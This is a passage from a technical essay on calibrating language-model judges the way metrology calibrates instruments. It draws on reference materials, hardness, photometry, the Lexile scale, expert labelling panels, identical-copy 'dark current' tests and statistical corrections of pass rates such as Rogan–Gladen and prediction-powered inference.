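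The Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM) helps manufacturers find a suitable reference. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures founded it in 2002 with the international federations for clinical chemistry and laboratory accreditation. Its experts review reference materials, reference procedures and the laboratories that offer them, and list the acceptable ones in a public database. Results should be traceable to SI units whenever possible, so manufacturers cannot simply choose the easiest hierarchy (JCTLM, 2021). The harmonisation protocol was new in the 2020 revision of the standard (JCTLM, 2021).

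Two restrictions in the previous edition, ISO (2003), matter for judges. It ruled out "horizontal" correlation, so two procedures at the same level cannot make each other traceable by agreeing. It also excluded nominal properties, such as the identity of a blood cell, and a judge's verdict is nominal. A pass rate is easier to make traceable because it is a count. Theodorsson accepts counts, such as the number of cells of one type in a volume of blood, as traceable if the laboratory validates its counting procedure and fully describes what it counts.

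### Hardness and light

Rockwell hardness is defined almost entirely by the test used to measure it. In the Rockwell C test for steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into the surface with a small force, increases the force to 1,471 newtons, then returns to the small force. If the cone now rests *h* millimetres deeper than at first, the hardness is 100 − *h*/0.002, so a difference of 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. The forces, lengths and times are traceable to SI units, but the shape of the cone, the sequence of forces and the formula are conventions. National metrology institutes follow the prescribed test on their best machines to assign hardness values to steel blocks, which factories use to check their own machines.

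Rockwell hardness is traceable even though it is an ordinal quantity, so traceability evidently does not require equal steps between values. Unequal steps therefore do not rule out traceability for a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, although averaging those ratings remains doubtful.

Photometry, the measurement of light as people see it, is closer to grading because it started from human responses. A watt of green light looks much brighter than a watt of deep red light, and people differ in how much. In 1924 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) combined experiments on more than 200 observers into a single curve, *V*(λ), which gives the relative sensitivity of a standard observer at each wavelength λ. If a lamp emits power *P*(λ), its luminous flux in lumens is

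683 × ∫ *V*(λ) *P*(λ) dλ.

A watt of light at 555 nanometres, where *V* is 1, gives 683 lumens. At 510 nanometres (green) and 610 nanometres (orange), *V* is about 0.5, so a watt of either gives about 344 lumens. Someone with unusual eyes may find one of the two brighter, but the lumens stay the same. An instrument can measure a lamp's power at each wavelength and weight it by *V*, so nobody has to judge the lamp by eye any more.

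Later experiments showed that the 1924 curve understates people's sensitivity to blue light. The CIE published a corrected curve in 1988 but kept the old one for ordinary use, because a change would have altered the rated output of existing lamps. The standard observer therefore describes average vision slightly inaccurately, but measurements based on it are still comparable.

A standard grader might play the same role for helpfulness, but it would be harder to define. The standard observer's response depends on one variable, so a short table covers every lamp. Nobody knows a short list of variables that determine how helpful a text is.

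### The Lexile reading scale

Researchers have found such a list for a simpler property, how hard a text is to read. Before that, in the 1970s, the Anchor Test Study had put seven American reading tests on a common scale, using results from more than 350,000 pupils. *Theory-based metrological traceability in education* (Fisher and Stenner, 2016) reports that the common unit stopped being useful as soon as publishers added new questions, because nobody had a theory that could predict how difficult those would be.

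Stenner's company, MetaMetrics, has since built the Lexile scale around such a prediction:

difficulty = *A* × log(mean sentence length) − *B* × (mean log word frequency) + *C*

Longer sentences and rarer words make a text harder. MetaMetrics estimated *A*, *B* and *C* from the difficulty of existing test passages, then rescaled the result so that texts for beginning readers score about 200L and those for the end of high school about 1200L. The formula can place a new book on the scale without testing anybody on it. Readers are scored on the same scale, and a pupil at 500L should answer about 75% of the questions on a 500L text correctly. When Fisher and Stenner wrote, American schools were receiving more than 30 million such measures a year.

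They claim metrological traceability for these results and state an uncertainty of about 71L for a reader who takes a well-targeted test of 36 questions. Eleven school years span roughly 1,000L on this scale, so that uncertainty is most of a year's progress. The evidence for the formula is also uneven. Across nine sets of test questions, its predictions correlate with observed difficulties at 0.65 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.84, which rises to 0.93 after corrections for measurement error and the narrow range of some tests. The lowest correlation comes from the US government's national assessment, where the formula explains only about 42% of the variation before correction.

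The US National Center for Education Statistics had five experts review the Lexile scale in 2001. In *Assessing the Lexile Framework* (White and Clement, 2001), the panel endorsed sentence length and word frequency as overall indicators, and said that decades of research had found no practical alternative that was much better. Its main criticism was that the formula ignores everything beyond the single sentence, as well as the difficulty of the subject. For example, splitting "The dog barked because it was hungry" into "The dog barked. It was hungry." lowers the score, although the reader now has to infer the connection. Shuffling the words within each sentence does not change the score at all. A Lexile measure can therefore be traceable to the formula and still be wrong about a particular text's difficulty. A language-model judge that rewards length or a confident tone would have the same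 weakness, even if it were well documented.

Michell's objection also applies to the scale, since its steps may differ in kind, like those of the five-level rubric. In *Causal Rasch models* (Stenner, Fisher and colleagues, 2013), the scale's developers propose an experiment to test this. If a text becomes 100L harder and the reader improves by 100L, the share of correct answers should stay the same. If this trade-off holds everywhere on the scale, they conclude, text difficulty and reading ability are both quantitative. Numbers that only ranked texts and readers would fail the test, because 100L would be a larger step in some places than in others.

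This test is more demanding than good fit to Rasch's model, which Stenner and colleagues agree is inconclusive. They call the link between the trade-off and quantity an "unproven conjecture". They also point out that temperatures could only be ranked for much of the concept's history. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it isn't evidence about reading.

### Memory tests with reference items

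NeuroMET, a European project on measuring neurodegenerative diseases, applies a similar idea to memory tests. In chemistry, a laboratory can often prepare a reference solution from a recipe. Melin, Cano and Pendrill (2021), in *The Role of Entropy in Construct Specification Equations (CSE)*, want to produce test items in the same way, by predicting their difficulty from their structure. They say their equations come close to "recipes for certified reference materials".

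They studied tests in which a person repeats a sequence of digits or of taps on blocks. Rasch's model gave each sequence a difficulty based on who managed to repeat it. The researchers then predicted that difficulty mainly from the sequence's entropy, a measure of its disorder:

entropy = ln *G*! − Σ ln *N*ⱼ!

Here *G* is the length of the sequence and *N*ⱼ is the number of times symbol *j* occurs. For a sequence of eight different digits, the entropy is ln 8!, or 10.6. For a nine-digit sequence in which three digits each occur twice, it is ln 9! − 3 ln 2, or 10.7. The equation predicts that the two sequences are about equally hard, because the repetition offsets the extra digit.

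Predicted and observed difficulties correlated at 0.98 on both tests, but this is weaker support than it seems because none of the sequences contained a repeated symbol. Their entropy therefore depended only on their length, and longer sequences are obviously harder to remember. Sequences with equal entropy also differed in difficulty. Three digits were about two log-odds units easier to remember than three taps, enough to raise a person's chance of success from 50% to 88%. Melin and colleagues also report that the predictions were much less certain than the difficulties they obtained by testing people. For now, a laboratory that needs a reference value for an item would do better to test the item on people than to predict its difficulty.

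For the project's other product, Melin, Cano and colleagues (2023) placed 57 items from five memory tests on one scale and published tables for converting scores between tests, in *Traceability and comparability through crosswalks with the NeuroMET Memory Metric*. For instance, recalling three words from one of the word lists corresponds to repeating six tap sequences. The tables let clinics that use different tests compare their patients.

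The tables are based only on German data, and their uncertainties cover random but not systematic error. The researchers also estimated each person's ability from two different subsets of the items. If all 57 items test the same ability, the two estimates should differ significantly for no more than 5% of people, but they did for 19.5%. The items may therefore test more than one kind of memory. Three words would then be equivalent to six tap sequences for some patients but not for others, so no conversion table could be right for everyone.

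### Anchor papers in essay grading

The INR, hardness and photometry each have a fixed procedure, a stable shared reference, tests of how other instruments' readings relate to that reference, and an organisation that maintains all three. Essay grading and attempts to measure mental attributes meet these four conditions less fully.

| Case | Procedure | Shared reference | Tested relation | Maintained by |
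|---|---|---|---|---|
| INR | Timing clots by hand | Reference thromboplastin | Straight line on logarithmic scales | WHO and reference laboratories |
| Hardness | Prescribed cone, forces and times | Steel blocks | Machine readings on the blocks | National metrology institutes |
| Photometry | Weighting power by wavelength | Standard observer | Detector response by wavelength | CIE and national institutes |
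| Lexile | Formula applied to the text | Formula and word counts | Correlations of 0.65 to 0.95 | One company |
| NeuroMET | Scoring recall right or wrong | 57 items of known difficulty | Rasch model, with doubts about a single ability | A research project |
| Essay grading | Rubric and training | Anchor papers | Agreement with set scores | Each testing programme |

Essay graders have used shared examples for more than a century. In 1912 the American educator Milo Hillegas published a scale for English composition made up of ten sample texts with assigned values. Teachers graded an essay by finding the sample closest to it in quality. Large testing programmes now choose sample essays, called anchor papers, for each essay question. Experienced graders score a batch of real essays, discuss their disagreements, and select examples of every score, including borderline ones, with notes explaining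 each score. New graders study these papers and must then score another set accurately enough to qualify. During grading, supervisors mix in essays with known scores to catch graders who have become too strict or lenient.

Anchor papers meet the condition of a shared reference, at least within one programme, and they supply the actual examples that IUPAC demanded. But they rarely come with a stated uncertainty, even when the experts who chose them disagreed. The written procedure is fixed, but graders tire and change their standards, so supervisors keep checking the graders.

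Programmes mostly fail to measure how a grader's scores relate to the reference scores. They use the qualifying set to decide whether a grader is good enough, and those who fail get more training or leave. Metrologists would call this a check followed by adjustment. A calibration would estimate the grader's error, for example 0.3 points too low, give or take 0.1, and that estimate would then be used to correct the grader's scores. Psychometricians can estimate such severity with extensions of Rasch's model, but many programmes only have two people read an essay and report how often they agree. This is the horizontal comparison that ISO ruled out, since two graders who share a bias will agree with each other.

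The testing programme maintains the anchors itself, and nothing connects a 4 on its essays with a 4 on another programme's. This resembles ISO's sixth hierarchy, in which results are traceable only to the manufacturer's own material. Such a manufacturer often keeps some samples from its first calibration panel to transfer their values to the next one. Some testing programmes do much the same when they reuse a question, mixing essays from the earlier year into the new ones. If this year's graders give the old essays lower scores than the original graders did, a fall in the average may be due to stricter grading rather than worse writing.

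## What could serve as the reference standard for a judge

A reference standard for a judge would be a set of texts that somebody has already labelled, much like a set of anchor papers. The labels would take the place of the mass stamped on a field weight. If a label is wrong, the calibration counts a correct verdict as an error, so the labels need a stated uncertainty too.

Laboratories already use reference materials for properties that are classes, such as the species of a plant. JCGM defines a *certified reference material* as one with a document from an authoritative body that gives its property values with their uncertainties and traceabilities, and a note extends both requirements to these nominal properties. However, ISO's *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024) calls metrological traceability "inapplicable to qualitative property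 values", because the definition covers only measurement results. It describes an unbroken chain of qualitative comparisons instead, and the producer states its confidence in the class rather than a standard uncertainty.

ISO's final draft of that standard (2023) describes several ways to assign the class. An expert can compare the material with agreed criteria and known specimens, as pathologists do with tissue. A laboratory can measure properties such as the melting point and accept the identity if the results fall within limits set in advance. The producer can also rely on provenance, documented evidence of the material's origin that is unbroken up to the final packaging. Reference texts for judges can get their labels in similar ways, from a panel of readers, a program that checks the text, or how someone constructed it.

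### Expert panels

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems answer questions about politics and current events, shows how much work a careful panel takes. The organisation Forum AI interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they assess political information, and turned what they said into written guidelines. Specialists applied the guidelines to real answers, and the team revised the wording until the specialists' agreement stabilised. At least two specialists then labelled each test item independently, and a senior expert decided the cases where they disagreed.

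The revisions raised agreement on classifying cited sources from 0.74 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The team then fitted language-model judges to the experts' labels. Each judge graded examples, and where its grades differed from the experts' labels, an AI coding agent proposed changes to the judge's instructions. This cycle continued until performance levelled off or reached a set threshold. This fitting was adjustment, and the data for a calibration came afterwards, when the team ran the finished judges on new items.

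| Task | Test items | Agreement among experts (α) | Judge against final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source, six classes | About 150 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Source under state control | About 150 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Factual claim supported | About 300 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Answer politically neutral | About 160 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Direction of political lean, three classes | About 100 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

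For each class, F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are correct with the share of true cases that the judge finds. The table gives the average over the classes, and 1 would mean no errors. F1 is a reasonable summary of quality, but it can't be used to correct a pass rate, because the correction needs sensitivity and specificity separately.

The reference is weakest for factual claims. The experts' written reasons show that they mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts can reasonably disagree about how much evidence "most" requires.

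Senior fact-checkers also reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim had an identifiable problem. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. The 60% figure combines expert mistakes with ambiguous claims. The guidelines told experts to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it and to mark ambiguous claims true, so the judge departed from the procedure when it marked an ambiguous claim false, even if its verdict was defensible. A calibration would have to count expert mistakes and ambiguous claims separately. The review also covered only disagreements, so it cannot show how often the judge and the experts made the same mistake.

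Even rare judge errors matter because NewsBench fails an answer that contains any false claim. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 contained 17 checkable claims on average. A judge with an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each supported claim would fail an answer with 17 supported claims about 16% of the time. Wilde and colleagues found that their judge tends to reject valid claims, so the 58.9% pass rate they report for this model may be too low.

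### Rater error and definitional uncertainty

When two experts label a text differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or the question may have no single right answer. Adding raters reduces the effect of mistakes. If each rater independently mislabels a clear item 10% of the time, the majority of three raters is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five 0.9%. But if half of all competent readers take "harmful" to include a certain joke and half do not, adding raters will not resolve the disagreement. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty, because the measurand is not defined in enough detail to have a single value. Asking the same people again some weeks later is a rough way to tell the two apart, since people tend to repeat their considered views but not their mistakes.

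*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons why a question may lack a single answer. A question is ambiguous if the context does not show what somebody meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". More context can resolve an ambiguity. For example, NewsBench tells its experts the date of each answer, which removes an ambiguity about what was true at the time. But more context would not settle how many states count as "most", so that question needs a rule.

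A further source of disagreement comes from the form that raters fill in. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable but have to choose one. They describe the labels for an item by

*O* = *F*(*E* *θ*),

where *θ* gives the shares of raters who, on careful reflection, would accept only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. *E* adds the raters' slips, *F* describes how they choose when they accept both, and *O* is the distribution of labels that the evaluator sees.

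Suppose raters make no mistakes, and 30% accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic", and 40% accept both. If a share *f* of those who accept both choose "toxic", the observed share of "toxic" labels is 0.3 + 0.4*f*. When *f* is 0.25, that share is 40% and the majority label is "not toxic". When *f* is 0.75, it is 60% and the majority label is "toxic", although no rater has changed their mind about the text. An evaluator who sees only the 40% cannot distinguish this case from one in which 40% of raters accept only "toxic" and 60% accept only "not toxic".

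Judges are usually compared by how often they agree with human raters, which can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong one. For example, a test set might contain 60 texts with a clear label and 40 that could defensibly be labeled either "toxic" or "not toxic". Judge A labels all the clear texts correctly and calls all 40 ambiguous ones "toxic". The raters chose "toxic" for only 10 of those 40, so A agrees with them on 70 texts. Judge B mislabels 10 of the clear texts but happens to match the raters on 35 of the ambiguous ones, so it agrees with them on 85. The comparison favors B, even though only B made real mistakes.

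The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), tests how much this matters on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. Guerdan and colleagues selected judges either by their agreement with forced single labels or by comparing the full sets of labels that people and judges considered reasonable. In the worst case, the judges selected by single labels performed 31% worse. The result depends on accepting that sets of reasonable labels are the better target, but that is hard to dispute when raters themselves say that two labels fit.

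What counts as performing worse depends on how the judge will be used. In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues considered filtering out toxic texts and estimating what share of a system's outputs is toxic. Both uses require a cutoff for how many raters must accept the label "toxic" before a text counts as toxic, and they treat the cutoff as a policy decision. Like the CIE's standard observer, the cutoff turns varied human responses into one agreed value. "Harmful" could likewise mean that at least half of a named population of raters accepts the label. This definition removes much of the definitional uncertainty, but the evaluator must then estimate the share from a sample of raters. If 20 raters split evenly, the standard uncertainty of that share is 11 percentage points, so items near the cutoff remain doubtful. A different population might also give a different reference value.

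A simple remedy at the rating stage is to let raters tick every label they find reasonable, or to offer "maybe" with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are defensible. Separating the remaining slips is harder because the model assumes that all raters slip at the same rate on a given item, which is probably untrue of a panel that mixes specialists and volunteers.

### Outcomes that a program can check

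Some labels can be determined by testing rather than by opinion. If a judge has to decide whether a function sorts lists correctly, an evaluator can run the function and compare its output with the correct result. Test suites usually try only some inputs, though, so a function that passes may fail on others. The uncertainty of a "correct" label therefore depends on how thorough the tests were. A "faulty" label is more certain, because one genuine counterexample is enough to establish it.

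Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, avoided the problem by choosing tasks with few enough possible inputs to test them all. They made 96 small programming tasks from eight templates. Each task had two correct programs, written differently, and a faulty one. A separate program tried every permitted input, 51,960 in all. The two correct programs agreed on every input, and each faulty program failed on at least one. For the permitted inputs, the labels therefore have almost no uncertainty.

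Three judges then compared the programs. Under two prompts, every judge called the two correct versions a tie on all 96 tasks. The judges also usually recognised the faulty version. With the simpler prompt, gpt-oss-120b preferred the correct program in every comparison, and Qwen3.8 did so in 96%. These are good results, but the tasks were easy, and the results do not apply to programs with unlimited inputs. They also concern only correctness, and a reader may reasonably prefer one of two correct programs for its clarity.

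Proofs offer certainty without that limit on inputs. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, including proofs about infinitely many numbers. The label "this proof establishes this formal statement" is then as reliable as any label available for testing a judge. If the judge is given ordinary prose, someone must also check that the formal statement means the same thing as the prose. For example, if the formal statement includes a condition that nothing can satisfy, the checker will accept a valid proof of a claim that applies to nothing.

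Program-checked references cover only part of what people use judges for. Developers need a judge mainly for outputs that no program can check, and calibrating it on checkable outputs helps only if its error rates are similar on both kinds.

### Items built to have a known answer

An inspector tests a shop scale empty to check its zero, then with a known weight to check its span. Usami and colleagues built equivalent tests for judges that compare two answers. To check the zero, they gave the judge two copies of the same answer, for which the only correct verdict is a tie. They named a preference between the copies after dark current, the current a light sensor produces when no light reaches it.

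The test of the span used answers of graded quality to ten tasks, each with a list of five required elements. For each task, the lowest answer contained none of the elements, and each higher answer kept those in the one below and added the next on the list. When two answers differed by one element, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better one 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 94% and Qwen2.5-14B 100%. When they differed by all five, all three models always picked the better one.

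This ladder also showed that an instruction can improve a judge's zero but worsen its span. When two answers contained the same elements in different words, Qwen2.5-32B stated a preference in 26% of comparisons. A stricter prompt reduced this to 0%, but it also lowered the judge's success on one-element gaps from 94% to 50%, because the judge now called many of those pairs ties.

The main experiment used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark in which one answer to each question is labelled "better". Usami and colleagues had not used these tasks in their earlier experiments. Under each of two prompts, two judges compared each better answer once with a copy of itself and twice, in both orders, with a worse answer of similar length. The neutral prompt asked for the better answer and allowed a tie. The strict prompt allowed a choice only if one answer had a material advantage. A judge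 counted as useful if the lower 95% confidence bound on its rate of picking the better answer was at least 0.75.

| Judge | Prompt | Preferred one of two copies | Picked the better answer | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 0.539 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 0.745 |

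All four combinations have a perfect zero, but both judges miss the usefulness threshold under the strict prompt. A judge that always answered "tie" would also pass the zero test. Qwen3.6 missed the threshold by only 0.005, so its result doesn't prove that the judge is useful, but it doesn't show that it is useless either. The perfect zeros are also inexact, because finding no preferences in 102 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%.

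Whether the strict prompt is worse depends on how bad a tie is compared with a wrong choice. For Qwen2.5-32B, the strict prompt cut wrong choices from 35 to 16 out of 204, but raised ties from 1 to 67 and produced one unreadable verdict. If an unreadable verdict is as bad as a wrong choice, the strict prompt is better only when a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice.

Other judges failed in the opposite way. When Usami and colleagues repeated the test with gpt-oss-120b and the neutral prompt, it was useful enough, with a lower bound of 0.853, but it twice preferred one of two identical copies, which put the upper bound on its false preferences at 6%, above the 5% they had allowed. The same model and prompt had shown no false preferences on the programming tasks, so a judge that shows none on one kind of text may still show them on another.

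Provenance provides the most certain labels, but only for simple properties. Two copies are equal in every respect, but two answers with the same required elements are equal only on that checklist. Qwen2.5-14B preferred the same answer in both orders in 27 of 60 cases where the elements were equal. It may have been responding to irrelevant wording, or one answer may have been better written. Usami and colleagues excluded a similar set of 51 pairs from their later analysis because nobody had independently confirmed that the answers were equally good. ISO's comparable rule for materials is that further evidence should confirm an identity based on provenance. A panel should likewise read a text that was written to be harmless, because the writer may have failed.

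### From labelled texts to a reference material

According to the ISO definition cited in *Reference materials for food authentication*, a reference material must be sufficiently homogeneous and stable, and fit for its intended use, so labels alone are not enough. ISO's 2024 standard, ISO 33406, explains how to assess these criteria when the assigned property is a class. Davis, Possolo and colleagues (2024), in *International Standard ISO 33406*, describe the standard as guidance that may later lead to requirements. Most of its questions apply to sets of texts, although it does not cover language models.

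A powder is homogeneous if every bottle in the batch has the same property. Every copy of a text is identical, so a set of texts is homogeneous if different parts of the set give the same result, and often they don't. Usami and colleagues ran another judge, Qwen3.5-35B, on 485 further RewardBench 2 tasks, and it passed both tests overall. Under the strict prompt, it picked the better answer 80% of the time, but only 38% of the time on tasks that tested whether an answer follows precise instructions. Anyone who calibrated it on a sample with few such tasks would overestimate its accuracy, so a certificate should state the mix of items and give label uncertainties for each group.

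The producer can estimate the label error rate by checking a random sample. ISO has a procedure for setting a confidence limit on the share of defective units in a batch. If an independent expert relabels 60 random texts and finds no errors, the producer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong. The same confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong requires about 300 texts with no errors. This works only for texts with a clear label, because on others the expert may disagree with the original label without either being wrong.

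It would be better for a producer to keep those difficult texts and certify the share of raters who accept each label. ISO advises certifying an identity only when confidence is high enough for the intended use, which may lead a producer to drop the difficult texts. The remaining set would have excellent labels but would be easier than the outputs the judge normally grades, so the judge's error rates would look too low.

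The certificate must also come from an authoritative body. IUPAC's *certified nominal reference material* must have documentation from such a body, along with examination uncertainty and examination traceability. NewsBench has guidelines, adjudicated labels and measures of agreement, but Forum AI wrote the guidelines, organised the labelling and built the judges. Because Forum AI keeps its full procedure for neutrality secret, another laboratory cannot produce further neutrality labels in the same way. The labels are therefore more like the in-house materials in ISO's sixth hierarchy than WHO's thromboplastin.

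### How reference items wear out

Reference materials usually have an expiry date, according to IUPAC's *reference material certificate*. The label on a stored text can become wrong even if the text hasn't changed. "Some restrictions remain in force" may be true in May and false in June, so labels for news need a date. NewsBench replaces about 500 of its roughly 3,000 prompts every month to keep up with events.

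Reference texts also become less reliable when they end up in a judge's training data. If a producer publishes the texts with their labels, developers may collect them from the web along with other training data. A later model can then recall a text's label instead of applying the rubric. Suppose a judge labels 80% of new texts correctly, but has memorised the labels of 150 texts in a public set of 500. It gets those 150 right and 80% of the other 350, for a total of 430, or 86%. The usual 95% interval is about three points either way, so it would exclude the judge's true accuracy of 80% on new texts.

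Texts that one judge has memorised are still good references for a judge whose training ended before they were published, whereas a worn field weight affects every scale that an inspector tests with it. How long a reference set stays usable therefore depends on the judge, and for many commercial models outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Usami and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have seen RewardBench 2 in training, since it is public, so the 102 tasks that were new to the experiment may not have been new to the judges.

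Copies and ladders are less vulnerable than labelled collections because anybody can make new ones from fresh text. A judge that learns to call identical answers a tie has also learned a correct rule. Evaluators can protect panel labels mainly by keeping the items private, but those who use a hosted judge have to send the texts to the company that runs it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the labels. A compromise is to publish the procedure and some examples, keep the rest private, and replace items regularly. The panel then has to relabel some old items alongside the new ones, as in essay grading.

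### Outputs beyond the reach of a panel

Panels have trouble judging outputs long before those outputs become too difficult for any human. The NewsBench experts agreed only moderately on single factual claims, even though they could look up sources. A panel may be unable to find the errors in a long proof or a million-line program at an affordable price.

Checkable outcomes are the most reliable references when a panel could not do the task itself, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A panel that could not have found a proof can still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, and a proof checker can verify the steps. Planted errors can also provide references. An engineer takes a program that has passed every available test, introduces a fault and confirms that the program now fails on some input. The altered version is certainly faulty,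 but the original may contain undiscovered faults. Planting therefore provides good references for specificity, the share of truly failing outputs that the judge fails, and weaker ones for sensitivity. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than those an AI system makes.

A panel can also assess a long answer in parts, as NewsBench does when it splits answers into single claims. This misses faults in the answer as a whole, such as a misleading omission in an answer whose claims are all true. For predictions, the eventual outcome can serve as the reference, but the developer may have replaced the judge by the time it is known. If experts use a language model to help with labelling, calibrating a judge against their labels becomes partly a comparison of one judge with another.

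Evaluators who have none of these references can calibrate on easier outputs and assume that the judge's error rate is the same on harder ones. Usami's ladder gives a reason to doubt this assumption. The judge picked the better answer every time when the gap was widest, but only 61% of the time when the two answers differed by a single element.

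## Calibrating a pass rate against human labels

An evaluator can correct a judge's pass rate using error rates measured on labelled answers, but not using the verdicts alone. For judges that compare two answers, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that an evaluator cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's preferences about presentation using the comparisons alone. Any correction for those preferences relies on an assumption, which the evaluator can test with a few trusted labels.

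### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose for now that the human labels are correct. Let θ be the share of a system's answers that truly pass. The judge passes a share *q*₁ of these, its sensitivity. It fails a share *q*₀ of the others, its specificity, and wrongly passes the remaining 1 − *q*₀. On average, its pass rate is

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Collecting the terms in θ gives

*p* = (1 − *q*₀) + θ(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

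The expression in the last bracket is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/*J*.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 (so *J* is 0.70) passes 700 of 1,000 answers, the corrected pass rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or 0.714. As a check, if 714 answers truly pass, the judge passes 643 of them and 57 of the other 286, for a total of 700.

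The two kinds of error nearly cancel here only because the true rate is close to two thirds. For this judge, the raw rate is too low when the true rate is above that point and too high when it is below. A system with a true pass rate of 30% would get a raw rate of 41%. The raw rate can only range from 20%, for a system that is always wrong, to 90%, for one that is always right. A true difference of ten points between two systems therefore shrinks to seven, if the judge's error rates are the same for both.

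The formula can also give impossible results. For example, it would convert a raw rate of 15% from this judge to −7%. This may be due to chance error in a small sample, or the labelled answers may not represent the ones that the judge graded. Negative results are usually replaced with zero, which hides the second possibility.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The inputs *p*, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are all estimates. Differentiating the formula gives the factor by which each one's uncertainty counts: 1/*J* for *p*, (1 − θ)/*J* for *q*₀ and −θ/*J* for *q*₁. If the judge grades *n* answers, and people have labelled *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad answers separately, the squared standard uncertainty is

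*u*² = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*².

Suppose that the sensitivity and specificity in the example each come from 100 labelled answers.

| Source | Answers | Standard uncertainty in θ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 1,000 | 0.021 | 26% |
| Specificity | 100 | 0.016 | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 100 | 0.031 | 57% |
| Combined | | 0.040 | |

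The raw rate alone has a standard uncertainty of 0.0145, and the correction nearly triples it. The two calibration terms contribute about 74% of the variance, and judging more answers would not reduce those terms. Judging 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 lowers the combined uncertainty only to 0.035.

Dividing by *J*² makes the estimated pass rate much less certain when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, *J* would be 0.20. With the same true pass rate and numbers of answers, the bracketed term would roughly double, and dividing it by 0.04 instead of 0.49 would increase the variance by a further factor of about 12. The standard uncertainty would be 0.20, so a 95% interval would cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

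Correction can make an estimate worse. In the example with the better judge, the raw rate is 1.4 percentage points too low. With sampling uncertainty included, its typical error is about 2.0 points, compared with 4.0 for the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recounts Greiner's 2003 finding that correcting for a medical test's errors can increase the mean squared error in this way. However, an evaluator who doesn't know the true rate cannot tell that the judge's errors nearly cancel. The evaluator can only estimate from the labels that the raw rate is too low by 1.4 points, give or take 3.5. The raw rate's small error bar does not include that 3.5-point uncertainty.

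### Using the labelled answers twice

People could also estimate the pass rate without the judge by labelling 200 randomly chosen answers. The share that passes has a standard uncertainty of √(0.714 × 0.286/200), or 0.032, which is lower than the 0.040 from 200 labels and 1,000 judge verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which the corrected judge does better than the labels alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited answers to grade, both must be at least 0.85, and near that minimum the judge helps only if the true pass rate is close to 50%.

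The Rogan–Gladen formula does poorly because it uses the labelled answers only to learn about the judge. It ignores what share of them passed, which is direct evidence about θ if somebody chose them at random. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this evidence too. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give an improved version, which for a pass rate is

estimate = labelled pass rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers).

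Suppose people pass 70% of 200 labelled answers and the judge passes 68% of the same answers. On 1,000 unlabelled answers, the judge passes 70%. The labelled sample was apparently a little worse than the rest. The original PPI sets λ to 1 and adds the whole difference, which gives 72%. But part of that difference is noise in the judge's verdicts, so PPI++ chooses λ to make the variance as small as possible:

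λ = Cov(label, verdict) / [(1 + *m*/*n*) Var(verdict)],

where *m* is the number of labelled answers and *n* the number of unlabelled ones. With the sensitivity, specificity and pass rate from the first example, λ is 0.57, and the estimate becomes 71.1%. If the verdicts carried no information about the labels, λ would be zero and the estimate would be the labelled pass rate.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive an estimator that has the smallest achievable variance in large samples. It replaces each verdict with the share of answers given that verdict that are truly good. In the example, 92% of the answers the judge passes are good, as are 24% of those it fails, so a "pass" counts as 0.92 and a "fail" as 0.24. The estimator averages these values over all the answers, then adds their average error on the labelled ones.

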